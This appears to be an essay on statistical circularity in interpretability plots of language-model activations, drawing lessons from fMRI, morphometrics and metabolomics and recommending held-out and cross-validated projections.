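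The same thing can happen when a researcher places another group of examples on a fitted axis. Suppose honest and dishonest activations truly differ by 3 standard deviations, with d = 4,096, n = 200 and equal variance in every direction. By the formulas for the class-mean direction, the fitted honest and dishonest activations center on about +4.8 and −4.8. New honest answers, drawn from the same distribution as the old ones, center on about +0.5. A researcher who labeled the new answers "evasive" might well conclude that the network represents evasion as halfway between honesty and lying.

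Kriegeskorte and colleagues checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 for circular analyses. They found at least one in 57 papers (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. They did not conclude that the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion might be small or affect only a secondary result. They argued that journals have an incentive to tolerate the error because it makes results look cleaner.

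They knew of no paper in their field that had reported a classifier's accuracy on its own training data, a practice everyone recognized as unacceptable. A scatterplot of activations along a probe's axis shows the same kind of training performance when it is drawn from the activations that trained the probe. Readers may be less suspicious of the plot because it doesn't include an accuracy figure.

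Under their proposed policy, a researcher first considers whether selection is necessary, since it is possible to test every voxel and correct for the number of tests. The counterpart for activations is to report every layer instead of the best one. A researcher who needs to select can use all the data for both selection and measurement after showing that the result would be independent of the selection if there were no effect. Otherwise, the researcher must select with one part of the data and measure with another. Cross-validation, which rotates the held-out part through the dataset, is acceptable as long as the researcher repeats the selection in every rotation. As a last resort, researchers can print the biased result and mark the affected parts of the figure.

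Independence between selection and analysis is hard to show, because a selection criterion can bias a comparison that seems unrelated to it. Suppose a researcher selects voxels by their combined response to A and B, and then compares A with B. If the experiment included more trials of A, the estimate for B is noisier. The selection then favors voxels where noise raised the estimate for B, so A comes out too low relative to B.

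Splitting the data also reduces statistical power. Kriegeskorte and colleagues reply that a researcher needs the selection data to arrive at a specific hypothesis. Without those data, the researcher could test only a more general hypothesis, which typically needs more data anyway.

### The argument over "voodoo correlations"

A second paper from 2009 caused a much louder argument, partly because it had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, asked how studies could find correlations of 0.88 or even 0.96 between activity in a brain region and a score for distress or anxiety. Measurement error should prevent this. If the true correlation is r, the expected observed correlation is

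r × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other),

where reliability is roughly how well repeated measurements of the same thing agree. Vul and colleagues put it at about 0.8 for good questionnaires and 0.7 for fMRI. Even a perfect relationship should then produce an observed correlation of just under 0.75.

"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" surveyed the researchers behind 55 articles about how they had computed 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a behavioral or self-report score. Of the 53 teams that gave details, 28 had correlated the score with each voxel separately, kept the voxels that passed a threshold, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data.

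Vul and colleagues then simulated 1,000 such experiments on pure noise, each with 10 people and 10,000 voxels. The reported correlations were very high, and the scatterplots looked convincing, with points spread evenly along a line. With ten people, a voxel passes a threshold of p < 0.01 only if its correlation is above about 0.7, and dozens out of 10,000 will do so by chance. Averaging those voxels pushes the correlation close to 1, because it preserves their chance agreement with the score and cancels most of their other noise. The class-mean direction combines thousands of small chance differences in much the same way.

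Selection can also create a false contrast between groups. In one of the surveyed studies, researchers chose a voxel in the insula, a region deep in the cortex, because its activity correlated with self-rated jealousy in men. They reported a correlation of 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, but the selection had inflated only the men's figure. Interpretability researchers would risk the same mistake if they fitted an axis to one model's activations and then reported that another model's activations separate less well along it.

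*Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (Lieberman, Berkman and Wager, 2009) defended the criticized studies. It argued that they had made a valid inference in a single step, by testing the whole brain for places where a reliable correlation exists. It said the printed correlation only described the result of that test, and the scatterplot was included to show that the correlation did not come from a few outliers.

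Even on this defense, the printed correlations are too high, and Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion”*, noted that every commentator had conceded this. The remaining dispute was whether anyone had treated those correlations as measures of strength. Vul and colleagues checked the literature and found that people had. One article used such a correlation to say that a brain region explained 74% of the variance in a behavioral measure, against 16% for a questionnaire, and suggested that personality research might now explain far more of human behavior. Vul and colleagues seem to be right on this point, because if specialists compared these correlations directly with ordinary ones, other readers can hardly have known better.

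They conceded that they had been wrong to call any single correlation impossibly large, since a sample correlation can reach 1 by chance. They also accepted that a properly corrected whole-brain analysis does find regions with a nonzero correlation, that most of the criticized studies had used appropriate corrections, and that their own all-noise simulation may have led readers to think otherwise. The version of their paper that circulated online had also missed 54 correlations. With that omission corrected, and even counting 35 correlations whose relevance they disputed, 66 of the 78 correlations above the expected ceiling still came from circular analyses.

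Yarkoni, another commentator, blamed small samples more than circularity. Vul and colleagues checked and found that larger correlations did tend to come from smaller studies, whether or not the analysis was circular. They thought the two problems made each other worse.

Nobody could say how large the inflation was in a given study, because it depends on the true effect and the noise, which readers don't know. Vul and colleagues had heard of only one reanalysis. It reduced a correlation of about 0.81 to about 0.56, so an effect remained, but the share of variance explained fell from 66% to 31%. One case is weak evidence of how inflated the other results were.

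*Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (2010) was written by five researchers from different sides of the argument, including Kriegeskorte and Lindquist. It gives each researcher's answers to the same 14 questions, followed by answers they could all accept. All five agreed that circular estimates are not useful measures of effect size and that inference from them is never acceptable. They also agreed that slight distortions are common and severe errors less so. Vul, the sharpest critic, thought that circular analyses rarely produce a result from noise alone. Nichols, a statistician who had earlier defended the field's methods, accepted that the estimates are biased but pointed out that the bias shrinks to zero as the true effect grows.

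They did not fully agree about figures. Kriegeskorte objected to printing circular plots as evidence, and Vul thought they were no more helpful than a drawing and more misleading. Nichols considered them crucial for specialists, who need to see whether outliers are driving a result. Poldrack wanted researchers to always draw circular scatterplots for their own use but not publish them. They concluded that such a plot can help tell a story but misleads when authors present it as evidence unaffected by selection. They recommended that it carry a disclaimer and a visible mark.

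The reassurance about outliers is also weaker than it seems. Kriegeskorte and colleagues had warned in 2009 that selection favors data whose remaining noise fits the hypothesis. The other points therefore lie closer to the line, which can make an outlier look like the end of a real trend.

Statisticians already knew about this problem. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”*, classed it as a kind of selection bias, which is neither recent nor peculiar to fMRI. Vul and colleagues trace it to 1950, when Cureton selected the items of a psychological test by how well they predicted a random outcome and then checked the test on the same data. The test appeared highly valid, and Cureton recommended dismissing all validity figures obtained this way.

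The error now appears on reviewers' checklists. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* illustrates it with a population of neurons whose average firing rate does not change after a manipulation. Researchers then group the neurons by their earlier rate and find that the quiet ones became more active. Chance alone can produce this, because a neuron that happened to fire little in the first measurement will usually fire closer to its average in the second.

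It's hard to say how far practice has improved. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* evaluated studies from ten journals over five recent years and found what it calls circular analysis of knowledge in 56% of them. This is a different error, in which researchers present as a discovery something that existing knowledge already implies. But the finding suggests that researchers in a field can learn to avoid one form of circularity without noticing another.

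### Between-group PCA in the study of shape

Geometric morphometrics describes the shape of a bone by the coordinates of points placed on it. Scanners have made it easy to record hundreds of coordinates, but the number of specimens often stays small. LDA then fails because the covariance matrix has no inverse. Many biologists turned to between-group PCA, which needs no inverse. Someone on the field's mailing list recommended it as having "NO restriction on the number of variables". The analyst runs PCA on the means of the g groups, which yields at most g − 1 axes, and projects all n specimens onto them. Axes of this kind also appear in activation plots.

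Thirty imaginary specimens can show what these axes do to noise. Each has 300 measurements, all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and the specimens are divided arbitrarily into three groups of ten. Each group's average typically differs from zero by about 0.32 in each measurement. Over 300 measurements these errors add up, and the three averages end up near the corners of an equilateral triangle. Each average lies about 4.5 within-group standard deviations from the triangle's center and about 7.7 from each of the other two averages.

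The two axes span the plane of the triangle formed by the three group averages, so the plot shows the full distances between the averages. The specimens in each group scatter around their average in hundreds of directions, but the plot shows only two of those directions. The reader therefore sees three compact clusters far apart. Drawing new random numbers gives the same triangle at a different angle.

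Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, derived a formula for this distortion. With g equal groups of m specimens that do not differ at all, the groups account for about

d / (d + g(m − 1))

of the variance in the plot. For the 30 imaginary specimens this is 300/327, or 92%. In the full 300 dimensions, chance differences between the groups account for about 2/29 of the variance, or 7%. The remaining within-group variation is in the data but not on the page.

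Cardini and colleagues also drew three random groups of 40 specimens with 12, 120 and then 360 independent variables. The formula gives 9%, 51% and 75% for these cases, and the groups moved steadily apart in the plots as the number of variables rose.

Real measurements are correlated, so the same authors repeated the exercise with more realistic noise. They took the covariances from 45 marmot jaws and from 171 vervet monkey skulls and generated artificial specimens with the same covariances but no group differences. They measured overlap by counting how often a specimen lay closer to another group's average than to its own, which should happen about half the time when two groups are identical. The false separation was weaker than with independent variables but still present. It was stronger for the monkeys, where 56 principal components are needed to explain 90% of the variance, than for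 the marmots, where ten are enough.

In another experiment, Cardini and colleagues controlled the correlations directly by making the i-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix proportional to 1/iᵇ. Raising b from 0 to 1 steadily reduced the false separation. With 80 variables, this change lowers the effective dimension from 80 to about 15, so the false separation should shrink if it depends on effective dimension. They say that the eigenvalues of many shape datasets fall at least as fast as when b = 1. That probably limited the damage in published work, though they stress that the remaining inflation varies from case to case and is hard to predict.

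Unequal group sizes add another problem. An average of five specimens is noisier than an average of fifty, so by chance it tends to lie farther from the overall average, and the first axis tends to point toward it. In studies of human evolution, researchers may have only a handful of fossils from one group, and that group can look the most distinctive just because it has the fewest fossils. An activation plot with several concepts is biased in the same way toward the concept with the fewest prompts.

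Cardini and colleagues traced the method to 1989, and as far as they could tell, nobody had noticed the problem in the thirty years since. They advise using fewer measurements and testing for group differences in the full set of variables instead of in the plot. If those tests find no differences, any clusters in the plot are extremely suspect. One scientist who helped recommend the method in 2011 publicly withdrew the recommendation in 2019.

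### PLS-DA in metabolomics

Metabolomics studies measure small molecules in samples such as blood or urine, often hundreds per person in a few dozen people. A standard figure in the field comes from partial least squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA), which is partial least squares with class membership as the outcome. With two classes, its first axis is the direction between the class means.

Given a table of random numbers with 40 rows and 100 columns, and half of the rows labeled "patients", PLS-DA will almost always draw two perfectly separated classes. The formula for the class-mean direction gives a false separation of 2√(100/40), or 3.2, along the first axis, which would leave about two of the 40 points on the wrong side. The second axis fits what the first left unexplained, and usually separates those two as well.

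In 2008, metabolomics researchers showed the same thing with real measurements. They had urine samples from 23 healthy volunteers, with 382 values from each, and split the volunteers arbitrarily into groups of 11 and 12. The plot separated the groups clearly, but the usual cross-validated score, Q², was −0.18 for the same data. A Q² of 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement on guessing the average, so the model predicted the groups worse than guessing the average would.

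They then measured how many of the 23 volunteers a model would misclassify under different ways of checking it. For random labels, they averaged the errors over 2,000 shuffles. An unbiased check should give an average of 11.5 errors on these labels, half of the total.

| Labels | How the researchers checked the model | Average errors out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | On the samples that fitted it | 1.5 |
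| Random | Cross-validation that also set the number of PLS components | 10.0 |
| Random | Cross-validation with that choice made separately | 11.5 |
| Actual sex | Cross-validation with that choice made separately | 3.35 |

Random labels produced fewer errors when checked on the fitted samples than a real difference between men and women did on held-out samples. Anyone comparing the two numbers without knowing how the researchers got them would choose the wrong one. In the second row, the researchers used the held-out samples only to choose the number of components, not to fit the model, but even that made random labels look somewhat predictable.

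The researchers concluded that nobody should use PLS-DA plots to judge whether classes differ. Others had already proposed cross-validated scatterplots as a solution, but those also have problems.

### How close is the comparison with activations?

In all three fields, the error arose because researchers had many variables and few samples, and used their hypothesis to help decide what the figure would show. Labeled activation plots meet the same conditions. The table applies the class-mean formulas to the examples above, treating every variable as independent with equal variance. It lists the separation between neighboring groups in within-class standard deviations.

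| Data | d | n | Groups | d/n | False separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random table for PLS-DA | 100 | 40 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Largest random-group experiment of Cardini and colleagues | 360 | 120 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Imaginary specimens | 300 | 30 | 3 | 10 | 7.7 |
| Urine samples | 382 | 23 | 2 | 17 | 8.2 |
| Activations of a 4,096-wide model | 4,096 | 200 | 2 | 20 | 9.1 |

In theory, then, an activation dataset of ordinary size is more vulnerable to this mistake than the examples that alarmed biologists and chemists. In practice, the marmot jaws are probably a better guide than the random tables, because a few directions tend to dominate both the jaw data and activations that haven't been standardized.

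The biggest practical difference is that new data is easier to get from a language model. In the joint paper, Nichols objected to collecting one sample to find an effect and another to measure it: "Life is too short and research budgets too limited to require double experiments". This objection is reasonable for brain scans, and researchers can't get another twenty fossil skulls on demand. The objection is much weaker for language models. Labeling still takes work, but a researcher who has 200 labeled prompts can usually write or generate several hundred more, and running them through the model costs little.

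Those prompts have to be new because a network produces the same activations, apart from rounding, each time it processes the same prompt. Neuroimagers can reuse the same pictures and treat odd and even runs as separate data, because a person who sees the same picture twice produces two different brain recordings. The chance differences in an activation plot come from which prompts the researcher happened to use, so only other prompts can reveal them.

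Closely related prompts also have to stay on the same side of a split. Kriegeskorte and colleagues similarly warn about splitting a single scanning run into alternate images, because noise persists from one image to the next and so ends up in both halves.

How different the new data must be from the original also depends on the claim. According to the joint paper, more recordings from the same people are enough to support a claim about those people, but a claim about people in general requires recordings from different people. By the same reasoning, new prompts can support the claim that one model separates honest from dishonest answers, but a claim about language models in general requires data from other models. Models trained on much the same text may not be very independent of one another.

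Interpretability researchers can also intervene in ways that would be impossible with a fossil and are very difficult with a human brain. They can add a fitted direction to the activations and see how the model's behavior changes on separate prompts, as Braun did, or repeat the whole analysis on a network with random weights. There is no reason to expect a direction that reflects only chance differences between two sets of prompts to push behavior consistently toward the label, so steering offers a check that doesn't depend on the plot. But the check becomes circular if a researcher tries every layer and many steering strengths, then reports the largest effect on the prompts used to find it. The 28 teams in the survey by Vul and colleagues selected their voxels in the same way.

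## Can a plot be circular if its axes were computed without labels?

PCA, t-SNE and standard UMAP compute a plot from the activations alone, unless someone first averages the activations by class, as in between-group PCA. But a researcher can make thousands of such plots from one language model and will publish only a few. If the researcher colors the points by label and keeps the plot in which the colors separate best, the labels have helped choose the axes.

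The researcher chooses a layer, a token position, a pair of principal components and a set of prompts. With t-SNE or UMAP, the researcher also chooses a random seed and settings such as t-SNE's perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbors considered for each point. With a clustering algorithm, the researcher also chooses the number of clusters.

People do make these choices by appearance. For *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (2026), Jeon, Park and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers who use these methods. Eight had tuned the settings by hand to get a plot that was easy to interpret or pleasing to look at, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four said they did so without understanding what the settings do. According to *DumbleDR* (2021), the inventors of t-SNE themselves invited users to try various settings and pick the plot they preferred. In a user study,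 *Understanding Bias in Perceiving Dimensionality Reduction Projections* (2025), Doh, Jeon and colleagues found that people favor eye-catching projections over faithful ones, and that colored labels strengthen this preference.

Software can make the same choice without anyone looking at the plots. De Bodt and colleagues list class separation among the measures people use to score a projection when labels are available. Tuning the settings to raise that score also makes the projection depend on the labels.

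### The best of many meaningless plots

Suppose the labels are assigned at random, with m examples in each class, and consider one principal component at one layer. The AUC averages 0.5, and its standard deviation is

√((2m + 1) / (12m²)).

This is about 0.092 for m = 20 and 0.041 for m = 100, so a single component chosen in advance will rarely look impressive.

Now suppose the researcher checks ten components at each of 32 layers, and that these 320 looks are independent. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so an AUC of 0.22 is as good as one of 0.78. In half of all such searches, the best look will be at least as extreme as a result that a single look would reach by chance about 0.22% of the time (1 − 0.5^(1/320)). That result is about three standard deviations from an AUC of 0.5, or 0.78 with 20 examples per class and 0.62 with 100.

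| Independent looks | Typical best AUC, 20 per class | Typical best AUC, 100 per class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 40 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| 3,200 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

An AUC of 0.78 corresponds to class means about 1.1 within-class standard deviations apart. The classes overlap considerably, but most people would see a difference between them. A scatterplot shows two components at a time, and the classes look somewhat further apart in the best scatterplot because a slanted line can combine chance differences on both axes.

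But the layers of a real network are not independent. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighboring layers hold much the same activations, and a chance difference at layer 14 usually persists at layer 15. If the 32 layers are equivalent to only four independent ones, the search amounts to 40 looks and the typical best AUC falls to 0.72 or 0.60. If all the layers were identical, the search would amount to only ten looks, one per component. Components within a layer are uncorrelated by construction, so they provide nearly separate looks.

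The effective number of looks can't be calculated from the model's design, but repeating the whole search with shuffled labels accounts for it. This number matters less than the number of examples. Increasing the looks from 320 to 3,200 raises the best AUC by 0.05 with 20 examples per class, while increasing the examples from 20 to 100 per class lowers it by 0.16.

Picking the best-looking PCA plot is usually a milder error than fitting an axis to the labels. In the equal-variance model with 100 examples per class, the class-mean direction gave a false separation of 9, whereas an AUC of 0.62 corresponds to a separation of about 0.4.

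Choosing the prompts by appearance is worse, because a larger sample doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose a researcher looks at a plot of randomly labeled points and decides that some prompts were ambiguous. The researcher drops the 20% of blue points furthest toward the red side and the 20% of red points furthest toward the blue side. The remaining points have an AUC of 0.72, whether there were 50 prompts or 50,000. Dropping 10% of each class gives about 0.60. Removing ambiguous prompts is reasonable if someone identifies them by reading them, before seeing where they fall in the plot.

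### Two hallucination studies

Language models sometimes produce fluent but false statements, known as hallucinations. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, Aiersilan (2026) paired true and false answers from four datasets of 400 items each, ran them through three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and saved the activation at each answer's last token.

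An appendix shows PCA and t-SNE plots for all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each plot uses the layer with the largest separation ratio, which is the distance between the class averages divided by the average spread within a class. Computing this ratio requires the labels, so the choice of layer depends on them, even though the layer was, as Aiersilan writes, "chosen independently of any trained probe".

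The selection did not make the results look better. In six of the 12 cases the ratio was highest at layer 0, before the network had processed anything, and the plots there show heavily overlapping clouds. Aiersilan attributes these peaks to token identity rather than truthfulness. This must be right, because an activation at layer 0 is just the stored vector for the answer's last token, so it can differ between classes only if true and false answers tend to end in different tokens. Aiersilan considers the plots at the layers where probes work best more informative, and puts a t-SNE plot of that kind in the main text.

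With 200 examples per class, neither way of choosing the layer could produce much separation if the labels were meaningless. The best of 66 independent comparisons (33 layers with two components each) would then typically have an AUC of about 0.57. Clear separation in the PCA plots at the probes' best layers therefore probably reflects a real difference between the two sets of answers.

Aiersilan also trained linear probes on 70% of the items and tested them on a held-out 20%, where their AUCs were between 0.904 and 1.000. The paper reports the best layer for each combination, chosen by the same test AUC, so these numbers are slightly too high. With about 40 test examples per class, choosing the best of 33 independent layers would raise a chance-level AUC only to about 0.63. The AUCs also vary smoothly with depth, and Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower them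 by at most 0.02.

The perfect scores have a different weakness. They come from a dataset of simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. Its 200 true statements are built from only 78 facts, so unless the wording varied, many of them occur more than once, and a random split probably puts copies of the same statement in both the training and test sets.

The second study used the labels to choose the number of clusters. Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, gave models false claims, some with fabricated citations, and collected activations from the responses. They reduced these to 100 principal components and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into k clusters around k centers. Neither step used the labels. To choose k, however, they scored each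 cluster by how far its hallucination rate was from 0% or 100%, whichever was closer, and kept the k with the lowest average score. A rate of 20% scored 20, and a rate of 95% scored 5.

This criterion rewards small clusters even when the labels are meaningless. If a coin toss decides whether each point is labeled "hallucinated", clusters of 100 points score 46 on average, clusters of 16 score 40, and clusters of four score 31. Clusters of one point are always pure and score zero. The average counts each cluster equally, so splitting off a few tiny pure clusters is enough to improve it.

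The labels also affected which layers were in the data. For each hallucinated response, Mao and colleagues kept the five layers whose attention patterns (how strongly the model draws on each earlier token) correlated best with token-by-token hallucination labels. For the other responses, they kept all 32 layers. The plotted points form a horn that follows the order of the layers. If the selected layers tend to come from one part of the horn, clusters there will contain more hallucinated responses, even if both kinds of response have identical activations at every layer.

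Mao and colleagues did not check their results on held-out data, but they also claimed little. They wrote that the clustering "does not reveal any obvious pattern", apart from two clusters with slightly higher hallucination rates, and called the visualization secondary to their work. The uneven choice of layers could account for those two clusters. If they had found very pure clusters, it would have been hard to tell whether the purity came from the model or from the choice of k. Standard tests for differences between clusters would not have settled this, because those tests have their own circularity problem.

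### What t-SNE and UMAP distort without any labels

t-SNE and UMAP can also mislead when nobody has selected anything. For each pair of points, t-SNE computes how likely point i is to have point j as its neighbor:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where the sum runs over all points other than i, and σᵢ is set so that each point has about the same effective number of neighbors. It then moves points around the page until similar probabilities, computed from distances on the page, match these as closely as possible.

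Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change the plot. It multiplies the top and bottom of this formula by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. Take two groups whose members are at distance 1 from each other and 10 from the other group. Adding 10,000 to each squared distance turns these distances into about 100.0 and 100.5. The distances within and between groups are now almost equal, but t-SNE can still draw exactly the same two clusters.

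Bergam and colleagues prove that any well-clustered t-SNE plot can come from data whose clusters are arbitrarily weak. They built a weakly clustered counterpart to a real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original. They also started with 200 points that were all equally far apart and changed the squared distances by no more than 1%. Different changes produced strikingly different t-SNE plots.

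One could see the same property as a strength. The impostor data keep the original order of the distances, so each point still has the same nearest neighbors. De Bodt and colleagues explain that when all the distances are similar, as is common in high-dimensional data, methods that preserve neighbors work better than methods that preserve distances. Earlier theory also guarantees that t-SNE will show clusters if they are well enough separated. So a t-SNE plot can be good evidence that groups exist while giving almost no information about how distinct they are.

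Real groups can also disappear. Bergam and colleagues sampled points from two high-dimensional clusters, which t-SNE displayed correctly. When they added one point at the average of the dataset, the clusters vanished from the plot. In high dimensions, independent points in a cluster lie about √2 times as far from each other as from the cluster's center, so when the two centers are fairly close together, a point between them becomes the nearest neighbor of almost every other point. Distant outliers are the nearest neighbors of almost no points, and t-SNE often draws them inside an ordinary cluster.

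UMAP pulls neighbors together more strongly than t-SNE and so tends to draw tighter clusters. De Bodt and colleagues note that in plots of human genomes, either method may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. If the same happens with activations, a half-true answer could land among the true ones, and the plot would show a sharp boundary that the network doesn't have.

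These distortions are a separate problem from circularity. If the labels are meaningless and nobody selected the plot, t-SNE may still draw two clusters, but each will contain a mixture of colors. Distortion can exaggerate a slight agreement between labels and neighbors, but it can't separate the colors when there is no agreement. Testing a circular plot on fresh examples makes the separation shrink or disappear, but this test doesn't reveal distortion, because t-SNE will exaggerate the gap in the same way when it is run again. To find the gap's real size, one has to measure it in the original activations.

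The two problems can combine, for example when someone tries several perplexities and keeps the plot with the widest gap between colors. A reader usually can't tell whether this happened. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers that used projections for visual analysis and found that almost none reported the settings or the random seed.

### When choosing a clear view is fair

Many researchers would say that illustration requires choosing a clear view. A concept may be visible at only some layers, and printing 32 plots is of little use if 25 of them show a blur. De Bodt and colleagues compare these methods to microscopes, which people have to focus before they can see anything.

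This seems right to me as a defense of choosing, but it changes what the figure can support.

A plot picked from many supports the claim that the labels separate in at least one of the views examined. A reader who knows how many views and examples there were can compare the separation with the best expected by chance from that many views. Without the number of views, the reader will probably assume that the plot is typical.

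The caption or methods section should state which layers, positions, components, settings and seeds the researcher tried, and whether the researcher could see the colors when choosing among them. De Bodt and colleagues recommend reporting the range of settings explored, putting alternative plots in a supplement, and independently testing any hypothesis that a plot suggests. A caption could read, "Layer 14 of 32, chosen because the classes separate most clearly there; Appendix B shows the other layers."

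It also helps to choose the view using labels unrelated to the ones under study. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) examined 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that scientists often use a projection first to confirm something they already know and then to look for something new, and warned that mixing the two can lead to spurious interpretations. To reduce this risk, a researcher could choose the layer at which topics separate best and then color the points by honesty, provided that honest and dishonest answers cover the same topics.

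Showing every reasonable choice is better still, because the conclusion may depend on the choice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested this for circuits, which are sets of network components thought to carry out a task. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings on one small model and one task, and 7,561 of them produced a result. Two randomly chosen results led to different conclusions 73% of the time. One of the two most common conclusions placed the behavior in early layers and the other in late layers. The study examined circuits rather than scatterplots, and results for one small model may not generalize, but a competent analyst could defend each of these settings.

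In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) come close to this standard for plots. To study how activations vary with position in a text, they reduce the data to six principal components and print all 15 pairs. For LLaMa, a clear pattern appears in the early pairs and fades in the later ones, and a single pair would not have shown that change. They also use UMAP plots to separate the outputs of two kinds of network component. They say they tuned the UMAP settings by trial and error, but they reran the method several times, found the separation in every run, and printed even the runs that outliers had spoiled. They also fitted UMAP on 100,000 activations and plotted a different 500,000, though for LLaMa both sets came from the same 64 passages of text.

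## How should the figure be redrawn on examples the projection has not seen?

The basic remedy is to fit the projection on some of the labeled examples and plot only the others, which don't share the chance differences that shaped the axis. The hard part is ensuring that the plotted examples didn't influence anything that was fitted or chosen, and that none of them is a near-copy of a prompt used for fitting.

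### One split, step by step

Suppose a researcher has 600 labeled prompts and wants to plot honesty at the layer where it shows most clearly.

1. Before making any plot, set aside 200 prompts, half from each class. Prompts that share a question, template or topic go to the same side.
2. Split the remaining 400 again, into 300 and 100. At each layer, use the 300 to compute the mean for centering, the standard deviations for scaling, any principal components, and the axis. Measure the separation on the 100 and keep the layer where it is largest. Choose the token position, the number of components and any ridge penalty in the same way.
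3. Refit everything at the chosen layer on all 400 prompts, and save the mean, standard deviations, components and weights.
4. Apply those saved numbers to the 200 untouched prompts, and plot only these.

The last step works only once, because a researcher who dislikes the plot and goes back to try another layer is then using the 200 prompts to choose the layer.

On Braun's scale, the class averages of the fitted prompts lie at +1 and −1. If the true class averages differ by 3 standard deviations, the variance is equal in all 4,096 dimensions, and the projection is fitted on 400 prompts, the class averages of unseen prompts would fall at only about +0.18 and −0.18. They would be 1.3 standard deviations apart, compared with 7.1 for the fitted prompts.

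Centering, scaling and PCA don't use the labels, so many people compute them on the whole dataset before splitting it. Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that this can bias the result substantially in either direction, depending on the problem. With several hundred activations, the bias from centering is probably small, but it is easy to avoid. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), which probes for malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads, scales each activation entry with statistics from the training split alone.

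### Why the layer needs its own split

Choosing a layer is a form of tuning. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, the cancer researchers Varma and Simon (2006) measured the effect of using the same held-out data for both tuning and reporting. They generated at least 1,000 datasets of pure noise, each with 40 samples, 6,000 features and two classes that did not differ. They used cross-validation to find the best setting for a classifier, then took the cross-validated error at that setting as the result.

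The true error on the noise datasets was 50%, but the estimates averaged 41.7% for a support vector machine and 37.8% for shrunken centroids. The shrunken centroids method, which is related to the class-mean direction, pulls the class averages together and then assigns each sample to the nearer one. Its estimated error was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets.

The cause is the same as in picking the best of many meaningless plots. If five settings have the same true error, and their estimates are independent and equally likely to be too low or too high, the lowest estimate is below the true error 97% of the time.

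Nested cross-validation repeats the tuning inside every fold, using only that fold's training data. In Varma and Simon's tests, it gave an average error of 54.2% on the noise and 35.3% on data with a real difference, where the true error was 32.0%. They attribute both overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't explain the noise result, because any classifier has a true error of 50% when the labels are random. Their outer loop left out one sample at a time, which has its own bias, described below.

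Adding data reduces the problem only slowly. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, ran similar simulations at several sample sizes and still found bias from ordinary cross-validation with 1,000 samples. Nested cross-validation and a single train/test split were unbiased at every size. Selecting features on the pooled data biased the results considerably more than tuning on it. They also reviewed 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, and found that reported accuracy fell as samples grew (a correlation of −0.70 with the logarithm of sample size). Poor validation could produce this pattern, but so could publishing small studies only when they succeed.

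The choice of method can also bias a result. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* compares 124 classifier variants and warns against reporting only the best result. An interpretability researcher who tries a class-mean direction, LDA and two kinds of probe should treat the choice among them like the choice of layer.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses nested cross-validation to test whether activations from a programming prompt predict if the model's code will pass its tests. The average AUC across 50 outer splits was 0.881. A researcher who shows every layer doesn't need to choose one, so they can skip the inner split.

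### Cross-validated scatterplots

Setting aside a third of 60 prompts leaves only 40 for fitting the axes and 20 for plotting. Cross-validation can use all 60 for both. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher fits the axes on nine tenths of the prompts, projects the remaining tenth onto those axes, and repeats this with a different tenth each time, so that every prompt is plotted on axes fitted without it.

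Holding out fewer examples at a time leaves more for fitting the projection, which increases the expected separation on held-out examples. With a true difference of 3, equal variance in 4,096 dimensions, and 200 examples, the expected separation is 0.68 when fitting on half of them, 0.90 when fitting on nine tenths, and 0.94 when fitting on all but one.

The ten folds produce ten slightly different sets of axes, however, and pooling their coordinates without aligning the axes would smear even real clusters. Alignment is easy for a single class-mean direction because the labels fix which end is positive, so the researcher only has to give every axis the same length. Principal components have no natural sign, so one fold's plot may be a mirror image of another's. The axes can also swap places or rotate. For example, three groups of noise form a nearly equilateral triangle, and its orientation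 can change from one fold to the next.

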